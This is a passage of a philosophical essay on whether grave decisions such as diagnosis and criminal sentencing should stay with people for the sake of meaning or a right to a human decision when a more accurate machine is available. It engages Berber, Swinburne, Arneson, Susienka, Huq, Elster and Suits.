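More likely, meaning rises more slowly than the stakes. A minister whose decision affects ten million people probably doesn't find it a million times more meaningful than one that affects ten, because there is a limit to how much meaning one person can get from one act. Suppose an error does ten units of harm and deciding is worth one unit to the decider. With a 2-point gap in accuracy, letting her decide adds 0.2 units of expected harm, so she should keep the decision. If the stakes become a hundred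 times higher and the meaning only ten times greater, deciding is worth ten units to her but adds twenty units of expected harm. The benefit to the decider's own life may therefore be the weakest reason for keeping people in charge when decisions are gravest. It is also a weak reason when decisions are trivial, if they give her no meaning, so it may be strongest for decisions that are serious but affect few people.

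### Less harm or more moral agency

Andrea Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, argued that humanity may have to choose between a world with less harm and a world in which people remain moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who rely on automated decisions will stop regarding themselves as responsible for them.
2. They will therefore act less and less as moral agents.
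3. Machines may come to make fewer harmful decisions than people do.
4. If so, people will have to give up either some of their moral agency or the reduction in harm.

For the first step, Berber relies on Andreas Matthias's argument that nobody is responsible for what they can't control, and nobody fully controls a machine that learns its own rules from data. A doctor can say she followed a system that was better than her and that other people designed and approved. The engineers and legislators can say they acted in the general interest, and so many of them contributed that each can disown the result. For the second step, Berber draws on Danaher's fear that people will become mere moral patients. She adds that many people would be glad to escape moral decisions because of the stress, guilt and risk of punishment.

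Both steps describe what people may come to feel, and a hospital could counter that feeling by naming a director who is accountable for the machine. Berber's dilemma would then remain in a weaker form, with one director exercising agency instead of twenty clinicians.

Berber compares the dilemma to the problem of evil, the question of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow evil. One answer, which she takes from Alvin Plantinga, is that God could have prevented evil only by denying people free will, and that free will is worth more than the evil it leads to. In an automated world, people would likewise do less harm because they would no longer act as moral agents. Anyone who thinks God was right to give people free will therefore seems to have a reason to keep the clinicians in charge.

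Berber admits that the parallel is imperfect. People who hand decisions to machines still have free will and could take the decisions back, although she thinks that never acting as a moral agent again would amount to being unable to. Another difference is that a world without free will would guarantee less evil, while a machine that learns its own rules reduces harm only if its designers succeed.

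The comparison with the free-will defense fails in other ways that matter more here. Clinicians who stop deciding these cases still make many other moral choices. In the theological case everyone receives free will, including the victims, but in the hospital twenty clinicians keep the power to decide while 10,000 patients bear the risk. A reason for God to permit harm also isn't a reason for people to permit it. Believers who accept the free-will defense still want the police to stop murderers, even though this thwarts the murderers' choices.

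Berber also points out that giving up agency would not be new. People leave their quarrels to courts because they are biased in their own cases, and most regard this as an achievement of civilisation. Nobody thinks a man should judge his own neighbour because he would find it meaningful. The precedent shows that someone can lose the power to decide a serious matter without having grounds for complaint, but it doesn't show that humanity can do without moral agency, because a court hands the decision to other people.

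She considers three responses to the dilemma: accepting automated decisions, banning them, or combining them with human judgment. She doesn't choose among them, but proposes that we weigh each area, or even each application, separately. We might accept machines where they would save hundreds of lives, but not where they would only raise profits. The proposal makes sense if we also ask who receives the gain. If a bank would automate its loan decisions only to save money, applicants wouldn't get more accurate decisions, and the bank would bear the cost of keeping its loan officers. The third premise is much easier to defend in that case than in a hospital.

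Deciding area by area has two difficulties. As Berber acknowledges, we first have to settle whether any benefit can outweigh the loss of agency, and which benefits can. The method could also miss a cumulative loss, because each of fifty handovers might look worthwhile by itself, yet together they could leave people with hardly any serious decisions to make. A society worried about that could limit the total number of handovers, but it would do better to keep the decisions where having people in charge harms others least than to keep the most serious ones.

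### The power to harm

A hospital might compromise by letting clinicians decide and having the machine quietly correct their mistakes. The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne, in *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), gives a reason to think that this would take away what made deciding valuable. He holds that responsibility for others is one of the greatest goods a person can have, and that it requires the power to harm them. A parent has a great deal of responsibility for her child because she can stunt the child's life as well as enrich it. By contrast, someone who can only surprise a friend with photographic equipment has little responsibility for him, because most of his life will go the same way whatever she does.

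Swinburne concludes that giving some people more responsibility makes harm to others more likely. He compares a God who prevented all harm to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but watches his every move and steps in as soon as he does something wrong. The elder son could fairly complain that his father had not trusted him to share his work. A clinician whose mistakes never reach a patient is in the same position.

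Swinburne's account of responsibility is persuasive, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the extra 200 errors. A clinician who erred in 4% of cases would have as much power to harm as one who errs in 6%. The extra errors come from limits on human skill, not from the nature of responsibility. Swinburne also thinks the best exercise of free will is to do good despite a strong temptation to do wrong, and a clinician who misses a shadow on a scan has usually not given in to temptation. She does choose whether to take care and whether to find out more, and he values those choices too. But if the machine is more accurate, finding out more would mean consulting it.

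One objection is that the patients suffer for the clinicians' benefit. Speaks (2006), in a set of lecture notes titled *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil*, uses the example of an evil doctor to present the objection that a good God would not make one person suffer for the sake of another's freedom. The notes mention that God, unlike the doctor, has authority over people and could not have asked them beforehand which world they wanted. Neither difference applies to a hospital, which didn't create its patients and can ask them what they want.

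Swinburne thinks God has the right to make people suffer, for their own good or someone else's, because they owe him their lives and everything good in them. He says that he himself has no such right over a stranger. Parents have a limited version of it, so they may send a child to a neighbourhood school that will make her somewhat unhappy, for the sake of good relations in the community. Swinburne also counts the state among those who care for others, but he thinks a carer's rights shrink as the people in her care become able to decide for themselves. Most patients are adults, so this gives little support to a legislature that wants to keep clinicians in charge. He also thinks a human carer may not make an unselfish sacrifice on behalf of people who can't decide, since only they can make it.

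Swinburne thinks even God's right has a limit, because each person's life must contain more good than bad, if necessary with the help of an afterlife. Eleonore Stump, whom he quotes in a footnote, finds it unjust for someone to suffer undeservedly if only other people benefit. Swinburne can reply that being of use is itself a great good for the sufferer. This may be true of a patient who volunteers for a risky drug trial, but it is hard to believe of a man who is ill for a month because his clinician wanted to keep making the decisions, especially if he never learns the reason.

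### Three ways to judge the trade

The break-even condition assumes a morality that adds up benefits and harms, regardless of who receives them. By that standard, the third premise is true when the accuracy gap is small enough, but false at ten months of illness per clinician, on any plausible view of what the clinician loses.

Many philosophers think that adding up gains and losses leaves out something that matters morally. McNaughton, in *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?*, defends a duty not to harm that is separate from the duty to do good. He cites W. D. Ross, who asked whether we may harm one person to give another a slightly greater benefit. Almost everyone thinks we may not. If that is right, the clinicians' gain would have to be much larger than the patients' loss. McNaughton thinks we should be stricter still about terrible harms. It might be permissible to torture an innocent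 person to prevent a nuclear war, but not to make a good situation better. Clinicians who have families, friends and the rest of their work are already in a fairly good situation.

A defender of the premise could answer that the disease harms patients, and clinicians merely fail to prevent some of that harm. That may be true of an individual clinician, but a law that forbids the machine stops others from giving patients a more accurate decision, like someone who holds back a lifeguard. The argument also doesn't apply to criminal sentencing, because a judge who passes too long a sentence imposes the harm herself. McNaughton also notes that we can call someone harmed when he is worse off than he ought to be by some reasonable standard. An error rate of 6% may have been a reasonable standard before the machine existed, but it probably isn't one afterwards.

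Scanlon's test, that a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects, compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Whether this protects patients depends on when we make the comparison. Before anyone falls ill, each patient can complain only about a 2-point rise in the chance of an error. If an error causes a month of illness, that averages about fourteen hours of illness per patient. A clinician who stands to lose the best part of her career seems to have the greater complaint, however many patients there are. After the errors have happened, a patient who has spent a month in bed can compare that whole month with her loss. If the error left him with an incurable cancer, his complaint is far greater than hers.

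It seems wrong to consider only each patient's odds when someone is practically certain to lose. The hospital knows that around 300 people a year will get a wrong decision that the machine would have got right, even though it can't name them. Considering only the odds is more reasonable when everyone who runs a risk also gains from it, as with a vaccine that has rare side effects, but these patients get nothing in return for the extra risk. If errors can be fatal, the patients have a serious complaint even before any decision is made, since few people would accept a 2-percentage-point rise in their risk of death for the sake of their doctor's career. The hundred patients a year whom only the machine gets wrong each have a complaint as strong as that of any of the 300, so it is natural to choose the option with fewer victims.

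Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. Clinicians use their patients to earn a living and practise a skill, but nobody objects as long as the treatment also serves the patient. A hospital that keeps a less accurate clinician in charge doesn't use her errors as a means either, because she would find her work no less meaningful if she got every case right. This makes the hospital different from a surgeon who kills one patient to use his organs.

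But if Swinburne is right that responsibility requires the power to harm, the clinician does need patients who are exposed to harm. His theory makes deciding more valuable, but it also strengthens the Kantian objection. He interprets Kant's ban on using people merely as means as applying only "on balance", so that we may use someone for the good of others if we are his benefactor overall and he was in no position to choose for himself. The hospital is probably its patients' benefactor overall. But most patients can choose, and by Swinburne's own principle nobody may make the sacrifice on behalf of those who can't.

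A practical way to apply the ban is to imagine the hospital telling the patient that it has a more accurate machine, but that its clinicians find these decisions meaningful and the law protects them. If the hospital would rather he didn't know, it is probably treating him merely as a means.

### Whether anyone has a right to decide for others

A defender of human control might refuse to weigh its benefits against its harms. In *A Deontological Theodicy?*, Reitan criticizes Swinburne for overlooking moral limits on how God may respond to evil. People face such limits too. We may not lock up everyone who might commit a burglary, however many burglaries that would prevent. If clinicians had a right to decide, taking decisions away from them might be wrong even though it would spare patients harm.

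In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson, 2019), Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a moral right to take part in decisions if their participation makes the decisions worse and so does serious and avoidable harm to others. He imagines five people in danger on a steep mountain who have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers. The other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal say because the decisions affect everybody equally. Arneson sides with the experienced mountaineers.

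He tests this judgment by changing the story. He thinks it still holds if a wrong turn would mean only broken bones or an extra night in the cold, so it doesn't depend on the risk of death. He would say the same if the five had to spend their whole lives descending, so it doesn't depend on the emergency being brief either. And the three aren't overruling the other two for their own good, since the two would be free to leave the rope and take their own path if that endangered no one else.

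Arneson uses the climbers only to illustrate his argument, and many people will doubt that what is right for five climbers is right for a country. But the clinicians have a weaker claim to a say than the two novices do. The novices want a say about their own lives as well as other people's, while a clinician who misjudges a stranger's chest pain doesn't risk their own life. Someone could therefore reject Arneson's conclusion about democracy but accept it about the hospital.

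His more general argument dates from 2004, and the draft handout *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* summarizes it. A basic right, in his sense, is one that people have whether or not it is useful:

1. A right that gives someone significant power over other people's lives can be justified only by its results.
2. A right to an equal say in politics gives people significant power over others.
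3. So it can be justified only by its results, and it isn't a basic right.

The second step is doubtful because one voter among millions has very little power. But a clinician who decides 500 cases a year has a great deal of power.

The first step is the controversial one. David Estlund discusses theories on which people have a claim not to be ruled by others in a one-sided way, whatever the results, though he argues that such theories must still take account of differences in knowledge. Even if these theories are right, they don't help the clinicians, because a claim against being ruled belongs to the people who would be ruled, and in a hospital those are the patients.

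Arneson's argument doesn't refute the third premise. He thinks we should choose institutions by their consequences, assessed impartially, and the meaning in a clinician's life can be one of those consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some defenders of democracy count improvements in participants' characters among its good results. But if Arneson is correct, the clinicians can't appeal to a right to avoid having their gain weighed against other people's interests, and it counts for no more than an equal gain to anyone else.

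### Patients who accept the cost

McNaughton allows that harming someone may be acceptable if he volunteers, so the best way to answer the objection about victims is to ask for the patients' consent. Suppose the hospital tells all its patients the two error rates, and 3,000 of the 10,000 choose a clinician. Between them, they will suffer sixty extra errors a year. Six clinicians can see them all, and those six can go on deciding with a clear conscience.

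Consent of this kind has to be informed, and the patient must have a real alternative. Even then, it supports only a rule that patients may choose a human decider, which is less than the meaning argument requires. A requirement to keep a human in the loop would impose one on the 7,000 who preferred the machine. A majority could vote for the requirement, but the minority still wouldn't have consented. And for many high-stakes decisions, individual consent isn't possible. A criminal sentence affects victims and the public as well as the offender, and nobody can opt out of a war their government has decided to fight.

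### Costs shared by people who also benefit

The trade would be fairer if the same people gained and lost. On the wider reading of the first premise, everyone gains from living in a society that people run. Say that the hospital serves a district of 100,000 people who are equally likely to need it. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of being one of the year's 10,000 cases, so keeping the clinicians adds a risk of

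0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

or 1 in 500 a year. If an error costs a month of illness, this amounts to roughly an hour and a half of illness per resident per year. Many people might pay that to live among doctors who still decide. If one error in ten is fatal, the added risk of death is 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 1% over fifty years, and fewer would.

This is the best defence of the premise, because it turns a sacrifice for twenty people into one that 100,000 people share in return for a benefit they all receive. The defence depends on all of them actually benefiting. Clinicians clearly gain something from deciding, but it is much less clear what a bus driver gains when a person rather than a machine decides about his neighbour's chest pain.

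The risk must also be spread fairly evenly, as it more or less is in medicine, because nearly everyone falls ill eventually. It is uneven in the criminal courts, where most defendants come from the same neighbourhoods and hardly any judges do. If only the clinicians gain, it barely helps that they share the risk. Over twenty-five years, the twenty clinicians would together suffer about one of the extra errors, while their patients would suffer 5,000.

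The hospital could shift the burden back to clinicians by running the machine in the background, identifying the errors it would have avoided, and compensating the affected patients out of the clinicians' salaries. A clinician who still wanted to decide would show that deciding was worth a good deal to her. But money can't compensate a patient who has died.

### Risks that societies accept for the sake of freedom

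No society minimizes harm regardless of what it must give up. Societies let people drive for pleasure, although this kills some pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and they don't lower speed limits as far as they could to save lives. If patients had an absolute right not to be exposed to any extra risk, almost everything would be forbidden. A defender of the meaning argument can therefore fairly say that 200 errors a year don't settle the matter by themselves.

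Drivers and pedestrians, however, are mostly the same people at different times, and nearly everybody benefits from being able to travel. People also accept some risks only because avoiding them would cost too much. If a safer self-driving car is available at the same price, the harm human drivers do becomes avoidable, and accepting it needs a new justification.

Bringing up children is a closer comparison, because parents have great power over someone who hasn't consented. Many children would do better with other parents, yet nobody proposes to give each child to the most competent adult available. Swinburne observes that social workers who watch over a family reduce the parents' responsibility, although he allows that there may be a good case for them. Most societies accept that some children will fare worse, and step in only when parents neglect or abuse them. But children usually want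 their own parents, and the relationship is good for both sides, whereas an emergency patient meets the clinician for ten minutes and mainly wants her to be right.

Juries might be a better precedent, since some countries let untrained citizens decide whether a defendant is guilty, and accept that they may be wrong more often than professional judges. Many citizens take a turn on a jury, and any of them might one day be the defendant. In some places a defendant can choose to have a judge decide instead. A rule that kept twenty clinicians in charge for their whole careers and gave their patients no choice would have neither feature.

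## Whether a person is owed a human decision

The wish to keep people in charge of grave decisions may have more to do with the person being decided about than with the person deciding. Someone who dislikes the idea of an automated court is more likely to imagine herself as the defendant than as the judge. Similarly, a defendant who can choose a judge instead of a jury has some say over who decides his case, and nobody supposes that he has this choice for the jurors' sake.

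People who dealt with a real automated office seem to have reacted in this way. In February 2023, Australia's corporate regulator was using AI to choose which complaints about company directors to investigate. Some people received a refusal in less than a minute, so they knew no human could have read their complaints. According to the magazine New Philosopher, they objected to AI making the decisions, whether or not the decisions were right. Their objection was presumably not that the regulator's staff were losing meaningful work.

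What defendants get from a human judge, and whether they have a right to it, is a separate question from what makes a judge's life meaningful. One judge might find sentencing dull while a colleague loves it, though both give every case their full attention. If people are uneasy about automated courts because they care about judges' lives, replacing the bored judge should trouble them less. For most people it probably wouldn't, because defendants get the same thing from both judges.

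### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade people even when the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect", the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents, whatever their merits. Her argument about the person decided about runs roughly as follows:

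1. Judges, doctors and citizens have duties to particular people because of the relationships between them.
2. Those people deserve recognition respect.
3. When a decision cuts to the core of someone's life, recognition respect requires a moral agent to bear its weight.
4. An AI system can't do this, and a person who merely reports its conclusion doesn't do it either.
5. So a judge or doctor who leaves such a decision to AI fails to show recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

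A judge can bear the moral weight of a prison sentence only if she endorses it for the particular person being sentenced, knowing what it will do to his life. Susienka thinks she ought to be emotionally affected by such a decision. AI can't replace the judge because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible.

Unlike the usual worry about responsibility gaps, Susienka's objection would remain even if the machine made no mistakes. An apology is a useful comparison. Software might write exactly the letter a remorseful man would have written, but if he never read it, the woman he wronged still hasn't had an apology from him. A criminal sentence is similar in that it is supposed to express the community's condemnation. But it also takes years of a man's life, and he has an interest in getting the right number of years whether a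 person or a machine chooses it.

The third step is the most doubtful, because a judge might show recognition respect without making the decision. She could hear the defendant, find out what prison would do to his family, study the machine's sentence and then adopt it as her own. Susienka objects to people who report a machine's conclusion "without taking it up and endorsing it", so the objection seems not to apply to a judge who does endorse it. If so, the defendant can have both recognition and the more accurate sentence. Susienka doubts that officials under pressure to conform would really make the machine's decisions their own, but that doubt is about institutions rather than what respect requires.

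If a judge can't provide both respect and accuracy, she has to weigh one against the other. Suppose she knows that the machine would spare the defendant a needless year in prison, but she sentences him herself out of respect. He may well value the year more than the respect. Susienka defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and wants public deliberation to settle which. She also allows that AI might sometimes be the best option all things considered. On her argument, the defendant loses something when a machine decides, but that loss doesn't outweigh every gain in accuracy.

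### Whether outsourcing degrades the deciders

Susienka also claims that people who hand over such decisions degrade themselves. She takes the term "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy needs every mature person to help form the values by which people live together. People who feel their contribution makes no difference stop feeling responsible for their society. Susienka fears that this will happen if AI infers what people want and acts for them. She adds that applying the law to particular people keeps open the question of whether it is right. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty on the man in front of her may conclude that the penalty is wrong.

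Of her two claims, this one is closer to the meaning argument, because it concerns the deciders' own lives. Like Danaher's fear that people will become passive, it is a prediction for which she offers little direct evidence. Most citizens never sentence anybody, and they could help form common values, as Dewey wanted, by debating the standard a sentencing machine applies. Her point about harsh penalties is better, since a legislator who fixes a penalty in advance never meets the people who will suffer it. But the benefit would go mainly to future defendants, and a court could get much of it by having judges study the machine's sentences and report the cruel ones.

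Losing responsibility is also different from losing meaning. A man who leaves every public question to others may neglect his duties as a citizen and still find plenty of meaning in his music and his children.

### Procedures as well as outcomes

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises the view, which he thinks is common among AI scientists and economists, that the right action is whatever best satisfies people's preferences. He argues that how we reach an outcome matters too, and compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mostly wants the most accurate diagnosis and is largely indifferent to whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But if a robot judge sentences a defendant, something important seems to be missing, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's. Tasioulas calls this missing element reciprocity among fellow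 citizens and considers it central to the rule of law. He also doubts that a machine could give reasons for imprisonment that the defendant would recognise as reasons, and points out that it can't answer for its decision as a human judge can.

People resist automated sentencing more than automated diagnosis, and the reason seems to be what each decision does to the person it is about. A diagnosis tells a patient something about his body, while a sentence blames a defendant and uses force against him in the community's name. The meaning that deciders find in their work can't easily explain the difference, because a doctor who finds tumours may love her work as much as any judge, and has as much to lose. If people wanted to protect that meaning, they should resist automated diagnosis just as strongly.

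Tasioulas presents the contrast as an intuition, not as a finding about what people think. Susienka groups doctors with judges, but one of her examples is refusing someone cover for a life-saving treatment. That refusal is more like a criminal sentence than a diagnosis because it determines what treatment the patient may have.

Participation also matters to Tasioulas. Like Nozick, he thinks there is more to a good life than how it feels, and he puts successful engagement with valuable pursuits at the core of well-being. But he applies this to work in general and to democratic politics, and a rule that keeps human judges in charge of sentencing gives hardly anyone more opportunity to take part in either.

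### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make the idea of reciprocity more exact. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be liable to suffer the effects of such decisions, so that the decider and the person decided about could in some sense change places. A juror who convicts a stranger knows that she might one day be the accused. They think this is among the best reasons for keeping criminal juries, although it isn't why juries were created. Because a machine can't go to prison, they suggest that courts won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

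Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later add, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They intend the argument to hold even if machines become better than people in every way a utilitarian would count, so the better-machine assumption doesn't defeat it.

It is unclear how likely the reversal has to be. A wealthy judge could commit a burglary, but she is very unlikely to stand trial for one. If the mere possibility of a reversal is enough, it may do little to make her see the defendant as someone like herself. If the prospect has to be realistic, many professional judges would fail to meet the requirement, as machines do. The argument therefore suits juries much better than judges.

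Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. It could then be necessary for human judges but not for machines. For example, the chance of standing trial may discourage human judges from treating people unlike themselves too harshly, whereas a machine has no social position to protect. This is a good objection if reciprocity is only a means to fair treatment, but it fails if people have a claim to be judged by their equals regardless of how fair the result is.

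### A right to a better machine

Despite its title, *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) rejects any general right to a human decision. The law professor Aziz Huq looked for a justification in accuracy, the interests of the person decided about, the quality of the state's reasoning and wider effects on society, and found none of them sufficient. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets him the same way, but Susienka names him as an advocate of the right.

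Huq begins with a case that seems to support a right to a human decision. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person made inquiries. Huq replies that we should judge the whole system, not one case. Human reviewers also reverse correct decisions, and the people who appeal may be those with the most money and know-how rather than those harmed by the machine's errors. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court stopped treating federal sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. Huq concedes that these differences alone don't prove that judges were making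 mistakes, but they do weaken the case for discretion.

Susienka complains that machines judge people by statistics: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me." Huq answers that human judges generalise too, and that a machine can consider evidence about an individual. He accepts that kinds of evidence differ, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has better evidence in one respect, because she would have noticed if it had been another colour.

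A court deciding what somebody did has reason to want evidence like the friend's, because punishment deters people only if it depends on how they actually behave. Huq thinks this gives the state, not the defendant, an interest in such evidence. That seems hasty, since an innocent defendant surely has an interest in evidence that would have been different if he had been guilty. But his claim would be to the right kind of evidence, which a machine could also use.

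Huq also denies that human decisions are always more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to expose his failings to a powerful stranger who decides his case in minutes and may dislike him. An impersonal system might spare him some humiliation. Huq suspects that the wish to deal with a human being is little more than a preference about manners, which later generations may not share. He admits, however, that he can't fully answer someone who holds that a state is legitimate only if people take part personally in its legal processes. Tasioulas's reciprocity and the argument from role-reversibility are related claims about what citizens owe one another, so Huq's article weakens the case for a right to a human decision without refuting it.

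He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The machine would have to avoid flawed data, meet its industry's usual standards and comply with requirements of due process, privacy and equality. He would still keep machines out of decisions for which there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, and out of ethical judgments, which he thinks much of the courts' work involves. People would therefore still decide many cases, but only because machines are unsuited to them, and that reason disappears under the better-machine assumption.

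### The willing defendant, the unseen decider and the careless judge

Suppose a defendant asks for the more accurate machine because human judges have treated him unfairly before. Susienka says she wouldn't prevent people from having AI judges if they want them, and mentions people with a history of biased treatment. This fits her argument about recognition respect, since overruling a man's choice of judge would be an odd way to respect him, but it doesn't fit her claim about the deciders, whose sense of responsibility would suffer whether or not he had agreed. Reciprocity is harder to classify. If citizens owe it to each other, the victim and the public may also have a stake in who passes sentence, and the defendant can't give that up for them. But none of these views would justify the judge in insisting on sentencing him because she would find it meaningful.

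Suppose a patient's insurer must decide whether to pay for his operation. A specialist he will never meet reads his file, thinks hard about what a refusal would mean for him, and refuses. By Susienka's standard she may have borne the moral weight of the decision, but the patient receives only a letter, which a machine could have sent. If he cares who decided, it must be because he wants someone to have actually considered his case, not because of how the letter makes him feel. The Australian complainants apparently wanted that too. Still, a stranger's unseen attention is worth much less to him than his own doctor's, and he might feel more respected if a machine decided and his doctor took the time to explain the decision. The specialist may find as much meaning in her work as a doctor who sees patients all day, so the meaning argument applies to her as strongly as ever, even though the patient's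 claim to a human decision is rather weak.

Finally, a careless judge might get through sixty cases in a morning and hardly look up. On Susienka's view, he wrongs the defendants even when his sentences happen to be right, because he doesn't bear the weight of his decisions. A right to a human decision must therefore be a right to a conscientious one, which these defendants don't get anyway, so they don't lose it if a machine replaces him. They may even gain some respect, because his indifference is insulting when he could have paid attention, whereas a machine that can't care about anyone doesn't insult them. The judge does satisfy the condition of role-reversibility, since he could become a defendant himself, but that possibility doesn't make him think about the people he is sentencing.

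### Who may give up the right

European law already treats human decision-making partly as a right of the person affected. As Huq explains, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless they explicitly consent. An Italian law of 2003 banned fully automated decisions in judicial proceedings outright, but gave people only a right to object to those made by private companies. According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population, including those of China and the United States, have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions.

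An outright ban and a right to object need different justifications. Whether the defendant can waive human judgment depends on whose interest it serves.

| Reason for a human decider | Whose interest it serves | Can the defendant waive it? | Would a bored but careful judge satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition respect | The defendant's | Yes | Probably, if she feels the weight of the decision |
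| Reciprocity or role-reversibility | The defendant's and other citizens' | Only his own share | Yes |
| The deciders' sense of responsibility | The deciders' and their society's | No | Yes, if she takes responsibility |
| Meaning in the judge's life | The judge's | No | On Metz's theory yes, on Wolf's no |

A defendant's waiver of a human judge, like a patient's consent, has to be informed and free. If defendants who asked for a human judge had to wait six extra months in jail, most would choose the machine to avoid the wait, and their waivers would not be free. Huq notes that private companies might start obtaining consent routinely, as they already do for much else. These problems are reasons to regulate waivers rather than forbid them.

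With those safeguards, the most plausible right to a human decision belongs to the person decided about. It is strongest when a decision blames or coerces him, and he can waive it. It also avoids much of the difficulty over who bears the risk of a less accurate human decision. A defendant who insists on a judge accepts the risk of a needlessly long sentence himself, though the public shares the risk of one that is too short. The argument from meaning does not avoid this difficulty. If every defendant in a district chose the machine, the judges would have nobody to sentence, and the defendants' right to a human decision would give the judges no grounds to object. A rule that protected the meaning in the judges' lives would require the defendants to appear before a judge even though they had all chosen the machine.

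## Whether people can be kept in charge for the sake of meaning

Suppose a legislature requires a human in the loop for sentencing and openly explains that a machine would sentence better, but judges' lives would have less meaning without the work. The law would be hard on offenders who would have chosen the machine, and it may not even help the judges. A judge who learns that the court keeps her for her own benefit may no longer find judging meaningful, which would make the argument from meaning self-defeating.

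### Benefits that people can't get by aiming at them

Someone who can't sleep often makes it worse by trying, because checking whether she is drowsy yet keeps her awake. Jon Elster, a philosopher and social scientist, calls sleep and similar conditions "states that are essentially by-products". They can result from actions taken for other reasons, but people can't bring them about by aiming at them. In *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, Elster also mentions forgetting, since trying to forget something may only fix it more firmly in memory.

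Theorists from Mill to Carole Pateman have defended democracy by arguing that the point of politics is to educate and improve the people who take part. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, agrees that political work can be deeply satisfying, but only if people do it for a serious purpose beyond their own satisfaction. He cites the historian E. P. Thompson, who was asked whether a rally in London would have any effect. Thompson replied that this wasn't really the point, because such rallies gave people self-respect. He added that Chartism, the nineteenth-century British campaign for working men's votes, had been good for the Chartists although they never got their Charter. Elster answers that the Chartists would never have said this about themselves, and that they gained self-respect because they believed they might win.

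Elster has no objection to praising such benefits afterwards, as Alexis de Tocqueville did when he studied American democracy from a distance. What he considers incoherent is to offer them publicly in advance as the reason for setting up an institution. The legislature does exactly this when it keeps judges for the sake of meaning. Applied to a judge, the objection runs:

1. Sentencing gives her life meaning only if she does it for some other purpose, such as justice.
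2. If the court keeps her only for the sake of meaning, justice doesn't require her to do the sentencing.
3. If she knows this, she can't seriously believe that she is sentencing offenders because justice requires it.
4. So a rule that openly keeps her for the sake of meaning takes away the meaning it was supposed to protect.

The first step fits Wolf's theory, on which a meaningful life requires loving something worth loving, but it can't be quite as strict as the example of sleep suggests. A retired man whose life feels empty may join a food bank to find meaning, and find it. If the manager then told him that a machine could pack the parcels faster and better, and that she switched it off on Tuesdays to give him something to do, he would probably stop coming. He would leave because he had learned that nobody needed him, not because he had set out to find meaning. The objection to the loop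 requirement therefore doesn't need Elster's claim that people can't get such benefits by aiming at them. It needs only the weaker claim that people find it hard to care about work they know is unnecessary.

Elster supports his view with examples rather than experiments, and judges might react differently from the man at the food bank. On a theory of meaning like Metz's, a judge's work could also be meaningful even though she thinks it pointless, so the legislature might give her a more meaningful life but would have trouble convincing her of it.

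### Sentencing as a game

*The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". For example, the easiest way for a golfer to get a ball into a hole would be to carry it there, but she agrees to hit it with a club from several hundred yards away. Suits's longer definition has four elements, and a judge who sentences under the loop requirement seems to meet at least three of them.

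| Element of a game | In golf | In sentencing under the loop requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that one can describe without mentioning the game | The ball is in the hole | The offender has a just sentence |
| Permitted means | Hitting the ball with a club | The judge's own judgment |
| Rules that forbid more efficient means | No carrying the ball | No leaving the sentence to the machine |
| Accepting the rules just so that the activity can take place | The golfer does | Some judges do |

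Suits illustrates the last element with a conversation between two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert. The quickest route, through B, is perfectly safe, but a rule forbids it, and Smith wants the rule repealed. Jones wants to keep it. He doesn't particularly care about being at C, but he wants to get there before Robinson and without going through B. Jones is in a race, and he realises that whoever applied the rule to Smith must have thought Smith was in it too.

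A judge who cares only about giving offenders just sentences is in Smith's position. The rule stops her from using the best means to do that, so she has reason to campaign against it. A judge who welcomes the rule because it lets her go on sentencing is more like Jones, and by Suits's definition she is playing a game. A third judge might accept the rule because she thinks offenders are owed a human decision. She isn't playing a game, because she considers the obstacle necessary.

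Many legal rules forbid efficient means without turning trials into games. For example, courts exclude confessions obtained by torture, even if torture would occasionally solve a crime. Suits notes that outside games, people usually rule out an effective means because it has other bad consequences, as when countries avoid using nuclear weapons. The ban on torture has this kind of justification, but a requirement to keep people in the loop only for the sake of meaning does not, because its whole point is to let the activity continue.

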